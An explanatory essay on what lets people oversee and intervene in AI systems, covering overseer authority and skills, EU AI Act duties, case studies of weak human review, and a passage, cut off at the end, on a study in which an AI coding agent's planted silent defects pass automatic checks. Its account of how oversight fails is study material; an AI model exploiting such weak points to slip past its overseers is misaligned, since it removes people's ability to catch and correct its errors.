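# What makes people able to intervene in an AI system: authority, skills, situation awareness, willingness and coordination

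## What an overseer must have in order to intervene

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people, called overseers, to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Laws, company policies and product designs treat it as a safeguard, sometimes the last one, in fields such as medicine, hiring and air traffic control. Oversight works only if overseers have permission to act, enough knowledge to act well, an accurate understanding of what is happening and the willingness to intervene. When several people share the duty, they also need to know who does what.

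A hospital's radiology department might use an AI tool to look for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspicious regions, gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage and moves urgent-looking cases up the reading list. A senior radiologist reads the scans alongside the tool's findings and can correct those findings before the report reaches the emergency doctors. A clinical safety officer, who does not read scans, tracks the tool's performance over weeks, looking for a rise in wrong flags or in corrections by radiologists.

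Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, work through a case of this kind and list how such a tool fails. It does worse when the patient moved during the scan or has had recent surgery, it can confuse calcium deposits with disease, and its accuracy may fall on scanners or patient groups unlike those in its training data. A missed bleed can delay a referral to neurosurgery, and a false flag can lead to unnecessary treatment. After a long run of false flags, staff learn to ignore the next one.

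### Oversight, monitoring and intervention

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight must be deliberate, a radiologist who spots an error by chance helps the patient but isn't providing oversight. A hospital has oversight only once it has assigned someone the job, trained that person and given the job a place in the organisation.

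Oversight consists of monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means continually comparing the system's behaviour and outputs with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervention is any act that changes what the system does or what follows from it, such as overriding an output, halting the system, escalating a case or ordering retraining. Both succeed if they make harm rarer or less severe, which they can do in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder because the human must notice a bad output that the system presents as normal. The most demanding is synergy, where the human corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone so reliably that the human and the system together outperform either one alone.

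*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws the boundary more narrowly. It too describes oversight as supervision by at least one person who can typically influence the system or its effects. But it treats monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions as separate duties that an overseer may also have. By that definition, the radiologist is clearly an overseer, but the safety officer is less clearly one. The wider definition suits the hospital better, because some of the tool's faults do not show in any single scan.

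For this reason, Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when the radiologist deletes a false flag or adds a bleed that the tool missed. Systemic oversight looks at many cases together and tries to prevent future harm by recalibrating, retraining or redesigning the system, or by changing staff training and working procedures. The safety officer, who works at this layer, can learn almost nothing from one wrong flag, but a jump in wrong flags in the weeks after a scanner update may be the first sign that the tool no longer suits the scanner's images. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital compliance officer can demand that the tool be retrained, and a regulator can restrict its use or withdraw its certificate. Under the paper's general definition, compliance officers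 monitor in real time, but in its CT case they rely on periodic audits and incident reports.

Overseers in every layer go through the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They also refer matters to one another. In the CT case, the safety officer reviews the emerging pattern, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it and reports to the vendor. So the person who can stop the tool depends on reports from others, who may understand the problem but be unable to stop the tool themselves. The layers describe roles, and one person can hold several. In the paper, reporting radiologists correct individual cases and senior radiologists review trends, but a senior radiologist who corrects a scan may well also help review that month's errors.

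### The five elements of oversight capability

Gaube and colleagues call an overseer's capacity to intervene "oversight capability" and divide it into authority, skills, willingness, situation awareness and coordination.

They use "authority" to mean that someone has granted the overseer access or permission. The radiologist, for example, needs a login that allows editing the report. But permission achieves nothing if colleagues ignore it, so a useful definition of authority must also include the practical power to make the intervention take effect.

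They define skills as the domain knowledge needed to carry out the intervention. The radiologist needs to be able to read a head scan, know how the tool tends to fail, and have enough practice with the reporting software to correct a finding quickly during a night shift.

Situation awareness is a correct understanding of the current situation, which the overseer gets from monitoring. It can be out of date within minutes, whereas skills last for years. A radiologist may know that calcium deposits cause the AI tool to make errors and still fail to notice a deposit in the scan on the screen.

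Willingness covers the overseer's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility. A radiologist lacks only willingness if they suspect an error and have every means of correcting it, but let it pass because a correction would delay the worklist.

Coordination matters when several people share the work. Suppose the safety officer records the rise in false flags in a monthly report, but the radiologists never hear of it. The patients are no safer, even though everyone did their assigned job.

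All of these elements describe people. Gaube and colleagues distinguish them from intervention feasibility, which is whether a suitable intervention exists and is practical at that moment, whoever the overseer is. Feasibility depends on how often someone would have to intervene, how much time and effort each intervention takes, what it costs, how urgent the case is, what harm a wrong intervention could do and which policies apply.

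Two other cases in the paper show that an overseer can be ready to act without having a workable intervention, and the reverse. An air traffic controller may be highly trained, alert and fully authorised, but cannot respond to a failing system by pausing everything, because aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait. Many air traffic organisations therefore make intervention feasible by keeping a basic backup system that does just enough to bring every aircraft down safely. A person with type 1 diabetes who wears an automated insulin pump always has a workable intervention, because they can suspend automatic dosing at any time. But the pump also doses through the night, and a sleeping wearer doesn't know what it is doing until an alarm sounds.

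The distinction helps in choosing a repair. Training or staffing may fix a lack of capability, while a lack of feasibility calls for changes to the system or the procedure. Feasibility and willingness overlap, though. The effort and cost of an intervention are listed under feasibility, and tolerance for risk under willingness. So if radiologists stop overriding the tool because each override takes ten minutes of paperwork, an investigator could file the problem under either heading, and shortening the paperwork would help in both cases.

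The list of elements came out of a 2025 research seminar and builds on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, with which it shares two authors. To test the wider framework, teams of co-authors filled in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and diagnostic radiology. The exercise revealed unclear roles and hidden dependencies. It did not measure whether overseers with all five elements catch more errors than those who lack one, so the evidence for each element has to come from elsewhere.

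### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask when a person can reliably do that. There must be an action that would prevent the harm, and the person must be able to carry it out. The person must also know that the danger exists and which action would prevent the harm, and must want to prevent it. They derive four conditions from this reasoning.

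The first requirement is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. This excludes "pseudo-options", which only appear to give the overseer influence, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or making decisions that the workplace disregards by default. An unattractive option still counts as a real one if it works, such as switching off the CT tool on a busy night despite the drawbacks.

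Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what each would lead to. This knowledge can have gaps as long as it is enough for the task.

Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and to follow through. A person watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be unable to concentrate when nothing happens for hours, and then the oversight fails however good their intentions. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. A very fast reaction can still count as self-controlled, such as when a worker hits the stop button by reflex as a factory robot swings towards a colleague.

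The last condition is fitting intentions. The overseer must aim to reduce risk while giving due weight to the interests of users and others. The paper's counterexample is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks a person of colour highly. This overseer has the necessary power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm.

Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also, on the paper's account, exactly what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. The paper therefore equates effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the hospital gives the radiologist four seconds per scan and no sign of how sure the tool is, the radiologist may lack epistemic access, and in that case is neither an effective overseer nor morally responsible for the missed bleed. Appointing someone as overseer does not by itself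 make that person responsible. Several parties can be responsible at once, for instance the overseer and the organisation that uses the system. The paper cautions against reading its account as a definition of legal responsibility.

Sterz and colleagues claim that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. It is easy to accept that the conditions are necessary, but harder to judge whether they are sufficient, because their definitions contain the words "sufficient" and "fitting". When an overseer fails, one can always conclude that some condition did not hold to a sufficient degree, which makes the claim very hard to refute. Sterz and colleagues accept this vagueness, arguing that a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different amounts of power and knowledge. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting requires,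 which is what a hospital most needs to know when deciding whether its oversight is good enough.

Neither paper matches the four conditions to the five elements one by one. A comparison of the definitions gives the following picture.

| Condition in Sterz and colleagues | Nearest element in Gaube and colleagues | Where the fit is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority, plus the skill to carry out the intervention | Causal power also presupposes that a working intervention exists, which belongs to intervention feasibility |
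| Epistemic access | Situation awareness, plus knowledge of the task and the system | One condition covers both lasting knowledge and knowledge of the moment |
| Self-control | No single counterpart | Parts of it fall under monitoring, situation awareness and willingness |
| Fitting intentions | Willingness | A person can be very willing to intervene and have bad aims |
| No counterpart | Coordination | The four conditions describe one overseer at a time |

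The self-control row is the hardest to match to the five elements. A radiologist in the eleventh hour of a night shift may have full permission, long experience, a clear display and a sincere wish to protect patients, but no longer be able to concentrate. Under the five elements, this would count as poor situation awareness, which describes the result but not the cause. Gaube and colleagues cover attention under monitoring, where they ask whether the relevant cues are available to the overseer and whether the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. They mention lapses of attention as one reason people fail to notice cues. Anyone who uses the five elements to assess an overseer should therefore ask separately about fatigue, boredom and workload.

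This section adds coordination to the four conditions in Sterz and colleagues' definition. For simplicity, their definition leaves out the responsibility of groups, although they think it could be adapted to include it. In a hospital where the safety officer sees the trend and the clinical lead has the power to suspend the tool, neither meets all four conditions alone, but together they may oversee it well if the officer's report reaches the lead.

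Skills have no row of their own either. The older paper deliberately leaves competence out of its definition and treats it as something that helps a person meet the conditions. It lists expertise in the task as supporting causal power and epistemic access, and training as able to support all four conditions. The five elements are more practical here because a hospital can check someone's training more easily than their epistemic access.

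### Hits, false alarms and the intervention threshold

An overseer rarely knows for certain that an output is wrong. Gaube and colleagues therefore describe monitoring as signal detection, an idea from the psychology of perception. The overseer gathers cues, such as a low confidence score or a highlighted region that looks normal to a trained observer, until the evidence seems strong enough to justify intervening.

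A decision of this kind can turn out in four ways. Intervening on a faulty output is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Intervening on a sound output is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct acceptance. These terms describe the overseer's decision, not the tool's output, and the two are easy to confuse in radiology. If the tool flags a bleed that is not there and the radiologist removes the flag, the tool has made a false positive and the radiologist has made a hit. If the radiologist removes the flag from a real bleed, the radiologist has made a false alarm, which may harm the patient.

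The intervention threshold is how likely a fault must seem before the overseer acts. Suppose an AI tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A radiologist who overrides it only when nearly certain might correct 30 of the errors and overturn 5 correct results. If the same radiologist overrode it at the slightest doubt, they might correct 45 errors but overturn 100 correct results. This difference comes only from the threshold, since the radiologist's eyesight and training are the same. A colleague who knows that the tool makes more errors on scans taken after surgery can better tell good outputs from bad, and might correct 45 errors while overturning only 5 correct results.

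The number of errors caught is therefore not enough to judge an overseer, since one who rejected everything would catch them all. Testers must also count the sound outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects. Both counts require knowing which outputs were faulty, so testers sometimes plant errors on purpose. Separating the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones from the threshold for intervening also helps to diagnose poor oversight. Weak skills or poor situation awareness reduce that ability, whereas willingness mainly affects the threshold, because an overseer who expects trouble for every override will wait for stronger evidence. The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and decision theory can express this trade-off in a formula.

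### What EU law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and systems with a safety role in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act divides this duty between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. In the hospital example, the vendor of the CT tool is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

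Paragraph 4 of Article 14, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation; stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself; interpret the output correctly; disregard or reverse it in any particular situation; and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

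According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, paragraph 2 obliges deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Paragraph 5 requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

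Of the five elements, the two articles cover authority, skills and situation awareness fairly well, but willingness is almost absent. Sterz and colleagues compared an almost final version of the Act with their own conditions and found little in it that corresponds to fitting intentions, although they expected its heavy penalties to push people towards compliance. The articles also barely cover coordination between overseers, apart from a rule in Article 14(5) that two people must separately verify certain biometric identifications. Sterz and colleagues also object that Article 14(4) mixes very concrete items, such as a stop button, with very vague ones, such as a proper understanding of limits, and that it omits understanding the system's inputs.

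Enabling people to oversee a system does not ensure that they oversee it well. A radiologist can still succumb to automation bias even if the vendor prints a warning about it on every screen. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes it as an open challenge to set clear standards for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough.

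Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, and legislators postponed them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems (the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act) and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), gives the 2028 date for AI covered by the EU's medical device rules, so that date applies to the CT tool.

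Even then the duties may not reach every hospital. A system already on the market before its start date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The European Union has also told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already protects people at least as well as the Act does. In those areas the Commission may limit the requirements of Article 14, but not those of Article 26.

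A larger change is possible for medical AI. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 that would move medical device law to a different section of Annex I, where very few of the Act's provisions apply. The July 2026 regulation made this move for machinery but not for medical devices. If legislators also moved medical device law, the CT tool would no longer have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, points out that the Commission could bring some of those requirements back through later acts.

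## Authority: permission, access and the power to make an intervention count

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to give overseers the necessary authority, but an organisation can grant some parts of authority and withhold others. For example, a hospital can easily write "may override the AI tool" into a radiologist's job description, but it also needs suitable software, a working procedure and managers who back the radiologist to make sure that the override reaches the emergency doctors.

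Authority has four parts. Formal permission means the organisation allows the overseer to intervene. Technical access is the means of doing so, such as a login with editing rights or a stop control that works. Practical effect means other people and systems carry out the overseer's decision and do not reverse it by default. Protection from reprisal means the overseer will not suffer for intervening in good faith, even if the intervention was a mistake.

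### What happens when one part is missing

Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells a story by the researcher Antonio Aloisi, who was on the waiting list for a flight that the airline's algorithm had overbooked. Staff were there to help sort out the problem, but the two free seats went to the first two people on the list, regardless of anyone's circumstances. The staff could presumably have entered other names, and those passengers would have flown, but they had no formal permission to depart from the list. This is one traveller's account, but it shows how a person can carry out the last step of an automated process without having anything to decide.

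People can have full permission to intervene and still lack the technical access to do it. Suppose hospital policy allows the clinical lead to suspend the CT tool at any time, the staff would comply at once, and nobody would blame the lead. If only the vendor's engineers have the administrator password and their support line is closed until Monday, the lead can't stop the tool over the weekend. The extreme case is a stop button connected to nothing. The factory worker beside the robot is allowed to press it, can reach it and would be praised by the company for trying, but pressing it doesn't stop the robot.

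Such a button is a pseudo-option in the sense of Sterz and colleagues, and so is a decision that the workplace ignores by default. An electrician can fix the button, but only management can change how the workplace treats decisions. Pressing the button in a drill shows whether it works. To find out whether decisions are being ignored, someone has to follow a sample of overrides and check what happened to each one.

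A decision has no practical effect if others disregard it. A radiologist may delete a false flag and see the software accept the change. Overnight, the hospital's records system then restores the tool's original findings by default, without anyone having decided to overrule the radiologist.

Defaults matter just as much when no one reverses a decision. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes a 2018 letter from an Amazon lawyer to the US National Labor Relations Board about a dismissed warehouse worker. According to the letter, Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone and said that supervisors could override the process. Both statements can be true, because if a dismissal goes ahead unless a supervisor steps in, the worker is dismissed whether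 the supervisor agrees or is simply busy, absent or unaware.

California has changed that default for some decisions. Under a law that the governor signed on 30 September 2026, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone from 1 July 2027. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output before anyone acts on it. A dismissal then no longer goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing. SmarterArticles doubts how much the change will achieve, because the supervisor may have only the system's own figures to check it against. More authority would not solve that lack of information.

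The last part, protection from reprisal, is the easiest to overlook because its absence leaves no trace in the software. A warehouse supervisor may have permission to cancel an automatic warning, have a login that allows it and see the cancellation take effect, then learn that the company counts each cancellation against the supervisor's annual review. Protection comes from the organisation and is separate from a person's willingness to intervene, since a brave supervisor will sometimes intervene without protection and a timid one may hold back despite having it.

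An overseer can also have full authority over individual outputs but none over the system that produces them. Sterz and colleagues suggest that for a university admissions tool, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. A radiologist with only those powers could correct the same error on every shift for a year without being able to make anyone fix its cause.

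### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

Many organisations let overseers accept a system's output with a click but require a written reason or a superior's approval to reject it. This asymmetry in authority can change what overseers do, even though both choices are permitted.

Suppose a benefits office allows its caseworkers to reject any AI recommendation. Each caseworker receives 40 recommendations a day, and reading a case file properly takes nine minutes, so reading all 40 takes six hours of a seven-hour day. Each rejection takes another 15 minutes, because the caseworker must write a justification and have a team leader sign it. The remaining hour is enough for four rejections, if the caseworker does nothing else. If the tool is wrong in six of the 40 cases, even a caseworker who spots every error must let two of them through, stay late or skim other files.

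Now suppose the office drops the signature requirement and asks for a 90-second note on every decision. Forty notes take the same hour, but rejecting now takes no more work than accepting, so the caseworker can correct all six errors.

These figures make the asymmetric rule look better than it is, because they assume that the caseworker still looks for errors as hard as before. A caseworker who knows that raising a doubt will take 15 minutes has a reason not to look. The rule also raises the intervention threshold, since a slight suspicion is no longer worth the trouble, and the errors that get through will tend to be the less obvious ones. The extra effort is a matter of intervention feasibility, but requiring it only when the caseworker disagrees is a matter of authority, because it makes the permission to disagree conditional.

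Requiring a superior's approval restricts a caseworker more than requiring a written reason, because it moves the decision to someone else. The caseworker can only propose rejecting the tool's recommendation. The team leader, who probably hasn't read the file, has to weigh a subordinate's opinion against that recommendation and may find it safer to side with the tool. The requirement also distorts what the office learns. The team leader sees every case in which a caseworker disagreed with the tool but none in which a caseworker wrongly agreed, so over time the overrides look to the team leader like the problem.

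Written explanations help developers find where the tool fails, and they discourage careless or arbitrary overrides. But caseworkers can also accept the tool's suggestions carelessly. An office could decide when to require an explanation by what is at stake for the person concerned. For instance, it could require one before any decision to stop a payment, whether the tool or the caseworker suggested it. This rule is also asymmetric, but it puts the extra work on the decision that can do the most harm.

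### Job centres in Poland and immigration enforcement in the UK

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an automated system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a report series on digital rights, frontline staff entered the data during a computer-based interview, and the system scored each entry from 0 to 8 and used the final calculation to assign a profile. One question, about the person's main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 preset answers. HIIG, a German institute for internet research, reports that 2% of unemployed people were assigned profile I, 65% profile II and 33% profile III. In many cases a person's profile was a barrier to particular kinds of help, and the rules made the profile difficult to change.

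So a clerk took part in every case, talked to the person and typed in the answers, but had little say over the result. A clerk who thought a profile was wrong may have influenced it more by choosing among those 22 answers than by using any right to correct it afterwards.

The official evaluation found that 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account of the government's decision to scrap the system. These figures measure opinions of the system as a whole, not how often clerks disagreed with a particular profile or tried to change one. Still, they make it hard to argue that the profiles went unchallenged because the job centres trusted them.

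The effective challenge came from Poland's Human Rights Commissioner, who took the system to the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that an act of parliament should have set out which data the tool could use. AlgorithmWatch also notes that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in the third profile, where the chance of help was lower. Clerks who met these people every day were well placed to notice such a pattern, but the commissioner, the court and the government had the power to act on it.

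The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action, including detention and removal. It uses a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, to review the tagging of people on immigration bail who wear a GPS ankle tag. This tool calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time a person must keep the tag, and recommends either keeping the tag or moving the person to a handheld tracking device. The Home Office carried out 1,768 of these reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, about 150 a week, and says it used the tool in all cases during that period.

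The campaign group Privacy International spent a year making freedom of information requests before it received some information about IPIC, according to its report *Automating the hostile environment*. In August 2025 it complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025) alleges that both tools often operate with limited human involvement because guidance to caseworkers is unclear and inconsistent, and "design nudges" encourage them to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The group argues that some decisions may in effect be solely automated, which would breach Article 22(1) of the UK's data protection regulation.

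If the allegation is right, caseworkers have formal permission to reject a recommendation, but the screen in front of them makes it less likely that they will. The allegation comes from a campaigner, not a regulator, although it rests on the Home Office's own documents. Outsiders will struggle to settle the matter. They would look to the instructions given to caseworkers to find out how hard it is to reject a recommendation, but the Home Office refused to give its IPIC training materials to another organisation, the Public Law Project. In a separate decision on IPIC documents, the ICO ruled that the Home Office could keep its remaining redactions under an exemption for the operation of immigration controls.

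### What regulators and legislators expect of reviewers

In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a briefing on mistaken assumptions about oversight. One of these assumptions is that human operators have the authority to decide. According to the briefing, people with a right to override a system may not use it because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system's recommendation later proves correct, or because they feel unqualified to challenge a system that works with complex or specialised data.

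Its example is the algorithm that Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used in 2020 to standardise grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society also offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

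The EDPS classes all of this as authority, although the remedies differ. An operator who feels unqualified needs training, and one who fears blame needs protection from reprisal. Neither would have enabled Ofqual's advisers to intervene, because they had formal permission only to advise.

As a precaution, the EDPS also proposes that when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, deployers should design oversight as if the system ran on its own. It cites a tool that police in Durham introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. Frequent agreement alone doesn't show whether officers were agreeing with a good tool or were afraid to disagree with a bad one. The rule is useful because a deployer can apply it without first finding out why its operators agree.

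A year later, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took up the same problem. Its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee considers that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" in automated decisions does not amount to meaningful involvement. According to Crick's summary in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), it expects a reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. These recommendations to the government are not yet law.

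An informed and independent reviewer can form a sound opinion but may be unable to act on it. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds a condition from engineering, that the reviewer must have real permission and practical power to act within the time available. Without this condition, an organisation could satisfy the committee's test with a reviewer who reads every file and sees the error but can only report it. The time limit matters because permission to stop a deportation is useless if it arrives after the flight has left.

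Colorado has gone further and made employers prove that a reviewer had authority. The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 for a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, if an AI system produces a score, rank or recommendation about a job candidate and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision. An employer can rebut the presumption, but on Staney's reading it must show what other information the recruiter considered, how long the recruiter could spend on the case and that the recruiter was free to reject the score. A record of recruiters who rejected high scores, and whose choices stood, would be much better evidence of that freedom than a line in a job description.

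### How overseers without control end up with the blame

An overseer who has only formal permission to intervene may be worse off than one with no authority at all. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

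She argues that control is spread across several people. Designers choose what the system does, managers decide how many people watch it and how fast they must work, and the operator acts within those limits, often with influence over only a small part of the outcome. But when something goes wrong, the operator's act or failure to act is usually the last human step before the harm, and the easiest to see. Investigators, journalists and courts are used to looking for a person who made a mistake, so they focus on the operator. The operator then gets a larger share of the blame than they had of the control.

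Elish adds that once people attribute a failure to operator error, there is less pressure to fix the design, and the same failure can happen again with a different operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but the indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the reactor's state and made the accident worse by cutting back the cooling water. Accounts that explain the accident only by the operators' mistake leave out the role of the people who designed the light.

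The argument depends mainly on two claims. The first is the factual claim that operators are blamed for more than they can control. Elish supports it with detailed case histories, which show that this happens but not how often. The claim also has to be checked in each case, because some operators have a working brake, a clear view and enough time, and fail to use them. The second is the moral claim that people should be blamed only to the extent that they had control. Sterz and colleagues' account of responsibility supports this, because it holds that a person whose only options are pseudo-options lacks causal power and so is not morally responsible for the outcome. A court or an employer may still hold that person to account, since legal liability and workplace discipline have their own rules.

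Formal permission without the other parts of authority can leave an overseer unfairly blamed. Because the permission appears in written policy, the organisation can point to it after an accident. It is much harder to prove that the overseer lacked a password, faced a 15-minute form or had a manager who frowned on overrides.

Organisations, like individuals, can be held liable for harm that others are better placed to prevent. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that deploy their systems. Those deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and they are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which applies Elish's moral premise to legislation.

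### The case for limiting authority

This does not mean that every overseer should be able to change everything. Organisations often adopt automated systems because people decide inconsistently, and Sterz and colleagues note the irony of then appointing those same people to correct the system. They cite research in which people overrode accurate or fair outputs because they trusted the system too little or themselves too much. Overseers can also use overrides to act on their own prejudices.

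Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, reports on a randomised experiment by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos. Education experts graded identical student work with identical grading recommendations, but one group believed the recommendations came from an AI system and the other believed they came from a human grader. The "equity gap" in grading was 22% larger in the group that believed it was supervising an AI. Experts tended to compensate when they found the supposed AI too harsh, so the label alone changed how they used their power to correct the recommendations.

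The 22% is a relative difference, so a gap that started small would still be small. The comparison shows that beliefs about the source can distort corrections. Because people in both groups could change grades, it does not show that the students would have fared better if no one could.

Fixed rules can also protect the people they apply to. If the airline staff in Aloisi's story had been free to choose, they might have picked the passenger with a funeral to attend, but they might equally have picked the one who shouted loudest or the one who looked most like them. A waiting list prevents such bias, though it also keeps staff from considering hardship.

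There is some evidence that people make better decisions when their options are limited. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, researchers found that decisions were more accurate when people had to stay within the set. However, under this restriction nobody can choose the correct answer if it lies outside the set. If the chosen probability is 95%, this could happen in as many as 50 cases in 1,000 on average, and more if the new cases differ from those on which the developers calibrated the method.

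These are reasons to design authority carefully, but they don't justify granting it only on paper. An organisation can separate the power to pause a decision from the power to replace it. For example, a caseworker could hold a benefit cut for two days without approval, while a second person who has read the file decides what happens next. A biased or mistaken hold then causes a short delay, and an unjustified cut doesn't take effect in the meantime. Pausing won't work everywhere. Air traffic cannot wait, and a delay may harm someone who depends on an urgent payment. In such cases, the overseer needs a safe alternative to switch to.

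Overrides can be biased, so the people who make them should be audited. An auditor can compare how often each overseer rejects outputs for different groups of people, and whether those rejections were right. The auditor should also check a sample of accepted outputs in the same way, because an overseer can discriminate by correcting the tool's mistakes for some people but not for others.

If an organisation has good reason to bind its frontline staff, someone else must have the authority to intervene, and the organisation should say who. The airline may be right to hold its staff to the list, but then the overseer is whoever can change how the list works, and the staff only apply it. Crick points out that people affected by an automated system need to know it was involved, understand enough to challenge it and have somewhere effective to take the challenge. A passenger who can complain only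 to the person at the desk has nowhere effective to take a challenge.

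## Skills: knowing the task, knowing the system and knowing how to step in

Authority lets an overseer's decision take effect, but the decision also has to be good, which takes three kinds of skill. Domain expertise is the ability to judge whether an output is right, which for the radiologist means reading a head scan. System knowledge is an understanding of how this particular AI tool fails, such as by confusing calcium deposits with disease. Practised intervention is the ability to carry out the right response promptly, such as correcting a finding, taking over by hand, rolling the software back to an earlier version or escalating the case to someone who can suspend the tool.

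A person can have any one of these skills without the other two. A senior radiologist on a first night shift at a new hospital can read any scan, but doesn't know which scans tend to mislead the tool or where in the software to enter a correction. An engineer at the vendor may know the tool's error rate on every model of scanner, but be unable to tell whether a bright spot is blood. An IT administrator who has rehearsed the shutdown can take the tool offline and return the scans to the ordinary worklist within minutes, but doesn't know when to do so.

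The three skills also take different amounts of time to learn. Reading scans takes years of study. A colleague can explain the tool's weaknesses in an afternoon, though the next software update may make the explanation outdated. Learning the shutdown procedure takes only a drill, repeated often enough that people remember it.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition of effective oversight because their other conditions largely cover it. They call a person competent, roughly, if that person knows what to do to accomplish a task and is able to do it. Knowing what to do is part of epistemic access, and being able to do it depends on causal power and self-control.

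That is reasonable in a definition, but less useful for finding out why an overseer failed. A radiologist who misses a bleed for lack of epistemic access may have been unable to read the scan, unaware of the tool's weakness, or working with a screen that hid the relevant image. Only the first two are skill problems, and they need different training.

### What 36 programmers missed

The most detailed recent evidence on overseers' skills comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising an AI coding agent, a system that writes and changes code on its own once given a task. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, several of whom had noticed only afterwards that they had accepted work without properly evaluating it. They then ran a laboratory experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python.

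Each participant completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In every round the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. A silent defect broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic checks. A visible failure made those checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that passing the checks did not guarantee a correct solution. After the first round they saw the results for their three solutions. Two outcomes were missing, which left 214 usable tasks, 71 of them with silent defects.

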